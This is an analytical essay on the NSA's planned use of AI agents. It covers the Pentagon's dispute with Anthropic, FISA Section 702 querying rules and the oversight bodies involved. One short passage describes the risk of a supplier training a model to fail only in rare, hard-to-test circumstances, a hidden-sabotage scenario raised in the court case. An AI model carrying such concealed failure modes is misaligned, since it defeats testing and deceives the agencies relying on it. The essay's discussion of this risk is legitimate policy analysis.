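Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, disagreed with the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

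On 25 September, the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

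At the same hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, raised what may be the Pentagon's best argument. He said AI changes so fast that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the model then in use or the one the military would need three months later. Running a fixed copy on a closed network protects the government from a remote shutdown, but not from something Anthropic might train into the next model.

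Testing new models before installing them should catch one that openly refuses military work. A model trained to fail only in rare circumstances would be much harder to catch, because testers find only the problems they think to look for. Any supplier could train a model that way. Whether Anthropic is more likely to do so depends on how one interprets its conduct, which includes Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

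Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

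The NSA's use of Anthropic's models currently seems to depend on an exemption from the Pentagon's ban. A future White House, or this one after another dispute, could withdraw the exemption.

### What suppliers allow on surveillance

OpenAI began talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, did not want its technology used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He also told the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's deadline passed.

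On 2 March, Altman said the agreement had been rushed, and the two sides amended it. The new version prohibits domestic surveillance of US citizens, including through the analysis of some commercially acquired data, but according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, its limits leave substantial ambiguity.

Anthropic's draft contract with the NSA reportedly bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" language.

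The two approaches could lead to different results for the same message. Suppose the trading company's sales manager emails a parts dealer in Ohio. A ban on processing Americans' data might stop the model from reading the email, because one of the correspondents is American. A ban on domestic surveillance might allow it, because the NSA's target is the foreign manager. Anthropic's clause would be stricter but harder to apply, since software often has to read a message to determine whose data it contains. Both interpretations rely on press descriptions of the contracts, and the exact wording could change the answer.

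Other suppliers may set no limits beyond the law. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services, and in February he told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. Under such a clause, the limits depend on what surveillance law permits and who interprets it. Nguyen argues that NSPM-11 leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set those limits, and he would give the task to Congress.

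### A new centre for AI

The NSA is reorganising while it negotiates with these companies. Matishak reported that in early September Rudd told staff about the plan for five mission centres, including one for AI, and set a 30-day deadline to carry it out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, likewise expected the work to begin in October.

Each of the five centres gets its own chief, so one official might become responsible for choosing and testing models across the agency. That could keep the centres from each buying their own models, but it could also put the people who choose the tools further from the analysts who know what a useful message looks like. Two current and former officials told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba know such fast change will "break things" and expect to adjust as they go.

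Otto noted that Nakasone, the former director who called the overhaul probably necessary, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI could gain if the NSA buys more AI, so he has a conflict of interest in supporting the plan. His caution about carrying it out is easier to trust, because it doesn't obviously help the company. He also said that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately and only 10% is under 30. The NSA has already lost staff to cuts, and the new centre will need people who can test a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without relying on the company's claims about it.

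## What surveillance law allows an AI to read

When a supplier's contract permits any lawful use, surveillance law sets the main limits on what the NSA can give a model to read. Most of that law predates language models. It governs whom the agency may target, what its staff may search for and what they may share, but includes little about the use of software to read data.

### Executive Order 12333 and FISA

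Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the basis for much of what the NSA collects abroad, for example from a foreign cable. No court approves the targets. The order's definition of foreign intelligence, quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), covers information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons. Read literally, it would cover the trading company's sales manager even if his carpet business were genuine. The government told the court that internal policies narrow what the NSA collects in practice.

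The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs most intelligence surveillance inside the United States. It created the secret court that wrote this opinion. For an individual order, the government must usually show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone or account in question. The court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies.)

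Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let the government collect intelligence without individual court orders. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want, along with rules for targeting, minimisation and queries. If the court approves these, the agencies choose the targets themselves. For each selector, they must explain in writing why they believe that its user is a foreigner abroad and that it will yield intelligence of an approved kind.

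By 2025 the court had approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking. The sales manager would fit the one on weapons of mass destruction. A hacker who works for a foreign government would probably fit the one on foreign governments, but an independent criminal might not fit any of them.

### How Americans' messages get in

The NSA may not use Section 702 to target an American, or to target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person in the United States. But if the sales manager emails a parts dealer in Ohio, the agency gets the email. This is lawful and is called *incidental collection*. FISA protects "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, such as the American shipyard.

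The amount of this material collected depends on who the targets are. Targets under the drug certification need no link to a foreign power. The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and said many of those might concern Americans. It rejected the first version of the certification in February 2025 and approved an amended one in April. The official statistics include the number of targets and searches, but not the number of Americans' messages the agencies hold.

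Minimisation rules govern what an agency may keep, use and share. A message is *raw*, or unminimised, until the agency has decided whether it contains foreign intelligence or may be kept for some other reason. Reports normally hide Americans' names, but in 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 US identities at other agencies' request, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

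Separate rules cover queries of raw data. Whoever runs a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. These requirements apply to all search terms, whoever they belong to, but an NSA lawyer must also approve a US person's term before anyone uses it to search content. The Justice Department later reviews every approval, and ODNI reviews a sample.

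| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person terms for searching content (NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA metadata queries using US-person terms | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| US-person terms used by the FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The number of targets rose by 20% in 2025. The FBI made 119,383 searches in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the number has since fallen a long way. ODNI attributes the drop largely to tighter controls and more cautious staff. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets.

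These statistics would be a poor measure of an AI agent's activity. The NSA counts each term approved for searching content once, however often anyone uses it, but it counts every metadata query. An agent that searched 10,000 times for one American's email address would add one to the second row of the table if it searched content, and 10,000 to the third if it searched metadata. If it read thousands of Americans' messages without using a US-person term, it would add nothing to either row.

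### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions while members argued over whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. In early June, a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement seemed possible, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats withdrew their support.

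*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026) reported that the House voted 198–218 on 11 June against an extension that needed a two-thirds majority. The authority lapsed at the end of the next day. The lapse repealed all of FISA's Title VII, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). That title also contained the sections under which the government obtained individual orders to target Americans abroad.

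Collection under Section 702 has continued because the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire. The court had approved another year of collection on 17 March, so it can continue until 17 March 2027. The rules on targeting, minimisation and queries still apply. A provider that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications it wants to collect through an American company. Section 702 had about 577 times as many targets in 2025 as the individual orders did, and many of those targets would not qualify for an individual order because they are not agents of a foreign power. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to look for other ways to collect on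 the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

In early December, Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director had written in November asking it to do so. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress takes over. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the programme, opposed renewal without major reforms.

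Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702, according to Michigan Public. That is a strong argument for keeping the collection, but a weaker one against a warrant requirement, which would apply only to searches for Americans' messages. The agencies argue that warrants would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches.

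### An agent reads a million messages

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent which servers a foreign hacker rented in March. Suppose also that the NSA holds a million messages collected under Section 702 that might help, and that 50,000 of them have an American sender or recipient. Whether the agent's reading of these messages counts as a query depends on how the agent works.

FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve stored communications. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* compares querying to an internet search. If the agent searches for the hacker's email address and reads the 400 messages that come back, it has run an ordinary query, and the usual standard applies.

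Automated searches of Section 702 data can count as queries that the government has to be able to justify, and it shouldn't matter that software chose the search term. In its 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court discussed an NSA system that automatically searched this data for identifiers the agency was targeting under Executive Order 12333. Nobody had confirmed that these searches met the querying standard. The government said that suspending them would "significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete intelligence, and later concluded that its internal policies made them compliant. The judge did not find this conclusion fully supported and demanded more information.

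Now suppose the agent opens all million messages and decides whether each one helps to answer the question. It uses no search term in the ordinary sense. ODNI's examples of search terms are phone numbers, email addresses and the names of people or companies.

One could argue that retrieval happens only when the analyst receives the 60 messages the agent selected. One could also argue that the agent retrieved a million messages, including 50,000 belonging to Americans, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to avoid unnecessary material. The published definitions don't settle which view is right. The analyst's question might itself be a term, especially if the software converts it into an embedding and looks for similar messages.

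The nearest precedent is a dispute over an FBI filtering tool that let users pick a person from a list of people in contact with a target and then read that person's messages. The Justice Department concluded that each selection ran a new query of raw data, using that person's account as the search term, although it appeared only to sort results the user already had. The department did not have the records to determine whether those queries had followed the rules, and the FBI switched the tool off.

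In the March 2026 ruling that approved another year of collection, the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), which cited an unnamed source. The New York Times reported that, under the ruling, narrowing a foreign target's results to one American's messages counts as a US-person query, and that the agencies would have to rebuild their tools. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed those details, and the ruling is still secret.

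If the Times is right, a step's legal status depends on its effect, whatever the software's designers call it. Many of an agent's steps could then fall under the query rules.

| What the agent does | Likely treatment under Section 702 |
|---|---|
| Searches for the hacker's email address | A query, which needs no lawyer's approval |
| Reads all million messages without a search term | Unclear |
| Sees the shipyard's name and searches message content for it | A US-person query, so an NSA lawyer must approve the term first |
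| Narrows the results to one American's messages | Probably a US-person query, if press accounts of the March ruling are right |
| Names an American in its draft | Not a query, but minimisation rules limit who may see the name |

Searching for the shipyard's name would be the hardest step to manage. An agent is useful because it follows each lead immediately, but here it would have to identify the name as an American company's, stop and wait for a lawyer. It often won't be clear whether an email address belongs to a US person, so the agent would have to apply the presumptions in the NSA's querying procedures.

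When FBI staff run many queries together in a "batch job", a lawyer must approve the batch, whatever its size. If one of 50 terms belongs to a US person, the FBI's systems treat all 50 as US-person queries. The same approach would work for an AI agent that plans its searches in advance, but not for one that chooses each search after reading the last result.

### Whether reading counts as collection, a search or a review

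An older Defense Department regulation treated electronic data as collected only after it had been processed into intelligible form. The department's 2016 manual, which binds the NSA, counts information as collected when an agency receives it, unless the information only passes through a computer momentarily. The NSA therefore can't argue under the manual that stored messages remain uncollected until a person opens them.

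The manual also requires staff to tailor "queries or other techniques" to limit irrelevant information about Americans. "Other techniques" seems broad enough to cover a model that reads everything. But the manual doesn't specify whether such reading counts as using the information, or how to judge tailoring when software reads a million items and shows a person 60.

"Search" also has a constitutional meaning, because the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that querying stored data is a separate event from collecting it, and that the Constitution may restrict it. A trial judge later found that some of the queries in his case had required a warrant. Those queries looked for information about a particular person, so the case did not settle how the Fourth Amendment applies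 to software that reads everyone's messages in search of an answer.

It is also unclear how long the agencies may keep data that the software has processed. Under the National Counterterrorism Center's rules, data remain raw if an agency has processed them only enough for someone to evaluate them. A machine translation probably fits that description, but a summary may not, because the model has already selected what to include.

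The FBI has had trouble with this distinction. It must generally delete unreviewed raw data five years after the certification expires. One of its systems automatically marked some items as empty, and the deletion software could treat any mark as a sign that a person had reviewed the item. As a result, the FBI may have kept some messages too long, and it can't tell which marks a machine made. The court thought the harm was probably small. If a language model labelled every item in a database, the same mistake could affect far more messages.

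Training a model on intercepts would raise a similar problem, because deleting the messages later would not remove what the model had learned from them. The querying standard has exceptions for training and testing, but these were probably meant for staff and conventional software. Applying them to the training of a language model would stretch their meaning.

### Does machine reading protect privacy?

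Defenders of the plan can point out that analysts would read fewer Americans' messages. Suppose a keyword search of a million messages returns 400, 20 of them involving Americans, and an analyst reads them all. If an AI agent instead reads the full million and passes on 60, three of them involving Americans, the analyst reads 17 fewer Americans' messages. Software can also replace names before the analyst sees them. In a related argument for queries in general, ODNI says a search can clear an innocent person who shares a suspect's name.

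But the agent has also examined 50,000 messages involving Americans. An analyst reading a hundred messages a day would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to read all one million. A hundred copies of a model, each taking a second per message, would need less than three hours. The shortage of readers used to limit surveillance in practice, whatever the law allowed. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar point in his company's dispute with the Pentagon.

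Once AI can read the database quickly, someone could ask it which Americans in the data are in debt or seriously ill. The query rules forbid this unless the question is reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence. But the time analysts would need to do the reading no longer limits such searches, so protection depends on the rules, on software that blocks improper questions and on people who read the logs.

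The defenders' argument also depends on what the agent keeps from the irrelevant messages. If it keeps nothing from the other 999,940, the argument is fairly strong. The argument is weaker if the agent stores a summary or a set of labels for each one, because the agency then gains a new index of Americans' private affairs, such as their debts, even if no analyst has opened the original messages.

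A warrant requirement might not resolve this. The main proposals would require a warrant for searches that use Americans' identifiers, but an agent that reads everything would not use any identifiers. Congress could address this by defining a query to include any automated selection of stored messages. That definition might also cover harmless functions such as spam filtering, so it would need exceptions.

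Foreigners would gain little either way. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that agencies could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant. Executive Order 14086, from 2022, gives people of all nationalities some privacy safeguards, but it doesn't require agencies to get a court's permission to read their messages.

### Data bought from brokers

The agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers, companies that gather and resell it. FISA's query rules don't cover purchased data, so they don't require a lawyer to approve searches of it that use a US-person term. Those searches also don't appear in ODNI's Section 702 statistics. The Defense Department's manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

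In letters that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying netflow data, including records of connections that stay entirely within the United States. Netflow records show which internet addresses connected to each other, when, and how much data passed between them, but not the content. The agency said it did not buy location data from phones it knew to be in the United States.

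Such data might show a cybersecurity analyst that the shipyard's computer had been contacting the hackers' server before the shipyard noticed anything or its lawyers agreed to share the logs. The same kind of data could show that a household often connects to an addiction clinic's website. An agent could search billions of such records and combine the results with intercepts, which no analyst could do by hand.

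In November, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole in any renewal of Section 702. For now, an AI supplier's contract may limit the use of AI on purchased data more tightly than FISA does. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, restricts some of that use.

### What NSPM-11 says about surveillance

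President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security bars agencies from developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The clause bans only what other rules already forbid, so it doesn't help decide whether an AI agent's reading counts as a query. The White House made agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but the memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

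The privacy group EPIC objects mainly to what NSPM-11 removed (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC says the new memorandum has no comparable framework and gives agencies little guidance on protecting privacy in practice.

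The administration could restore some of this through the AI governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered within 90 days. That policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules require extra checks on high-impact uses. But "where appropriate" is vague enough that an official could probably exempt intelligence analysis.

EPIC also criticises NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", when legal protections also cover US persons who are not citizens, such as permanent residents. A presidential memorandum can't change FISA's definition of a US person. But if engineers copied the narrower phrase into an agent's settings, the software could treat a green-card holder's email address as a foreigner's.

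### Who can inspect the NSA's use of AI

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has the strongest powers over Section 702 data. It can demand reports, restrict a programme or refuse to approve it, and appoint outside experts in technology or civil liberties as advisers. But it depends heavily on the government to report its own mistakes, and it does not supervise collection under Executive Order 12333. The FBI's missing records also show how an investigation can fail. Inspectors can't tell whether an AI agent followed the rules if its logs don't record what it read and why.

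The public currently can't read what the court said about filters in March. A 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing significant rulings for release. The deadline for the March ruling passed on 13 September, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the ruling was still secret almost two weeks later. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026), a critic of the programme accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct.

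Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff made the same accusation of lawbreaking in October and gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay. According to *Senators* (2026), citing WIRED, the court had objected to filters that bypassed required approvals, written justifications and records. The ruling was still unpublished in early December, so Congress may vote on Section 702 before the public can read the court's most relevant opinion on automated sifting.

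Members of Congress have more access than the public. The intelligence committees can question NSA officials in secret, and the 2024 law lets certain members and staff attend the court's proceedings. In April, the leaders of the Senate committee, one from each party, asked for the ruling to be released within 15 days, without success. Congress can also withhold money, or let a surveillance power expire as it did in June.

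The NSA's inspector general can examine the agency's systems from the inside, including those that hold data collected under Executive Order 12333. The office is therefore well placed to test an AI agent with real queries and read its logs, though most of its detailed findings would be classified. Its independence is limited because the president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen at other agencies, including the Defense Department's.

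The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it with one member. The board might seem the natural body to publish a study of AI and intercepted messages, since its 2014 report on Section 702 is still one of the fullest public accounts of how the programme works. Even without a quorum, it released a report in September 2025, which found that the intelligence agencies had successfully updated their policies to meet the 2022 order on privacy safeguards. That report reviewed written policies and procedures, so its finding does not establish that the agencies' software complies.
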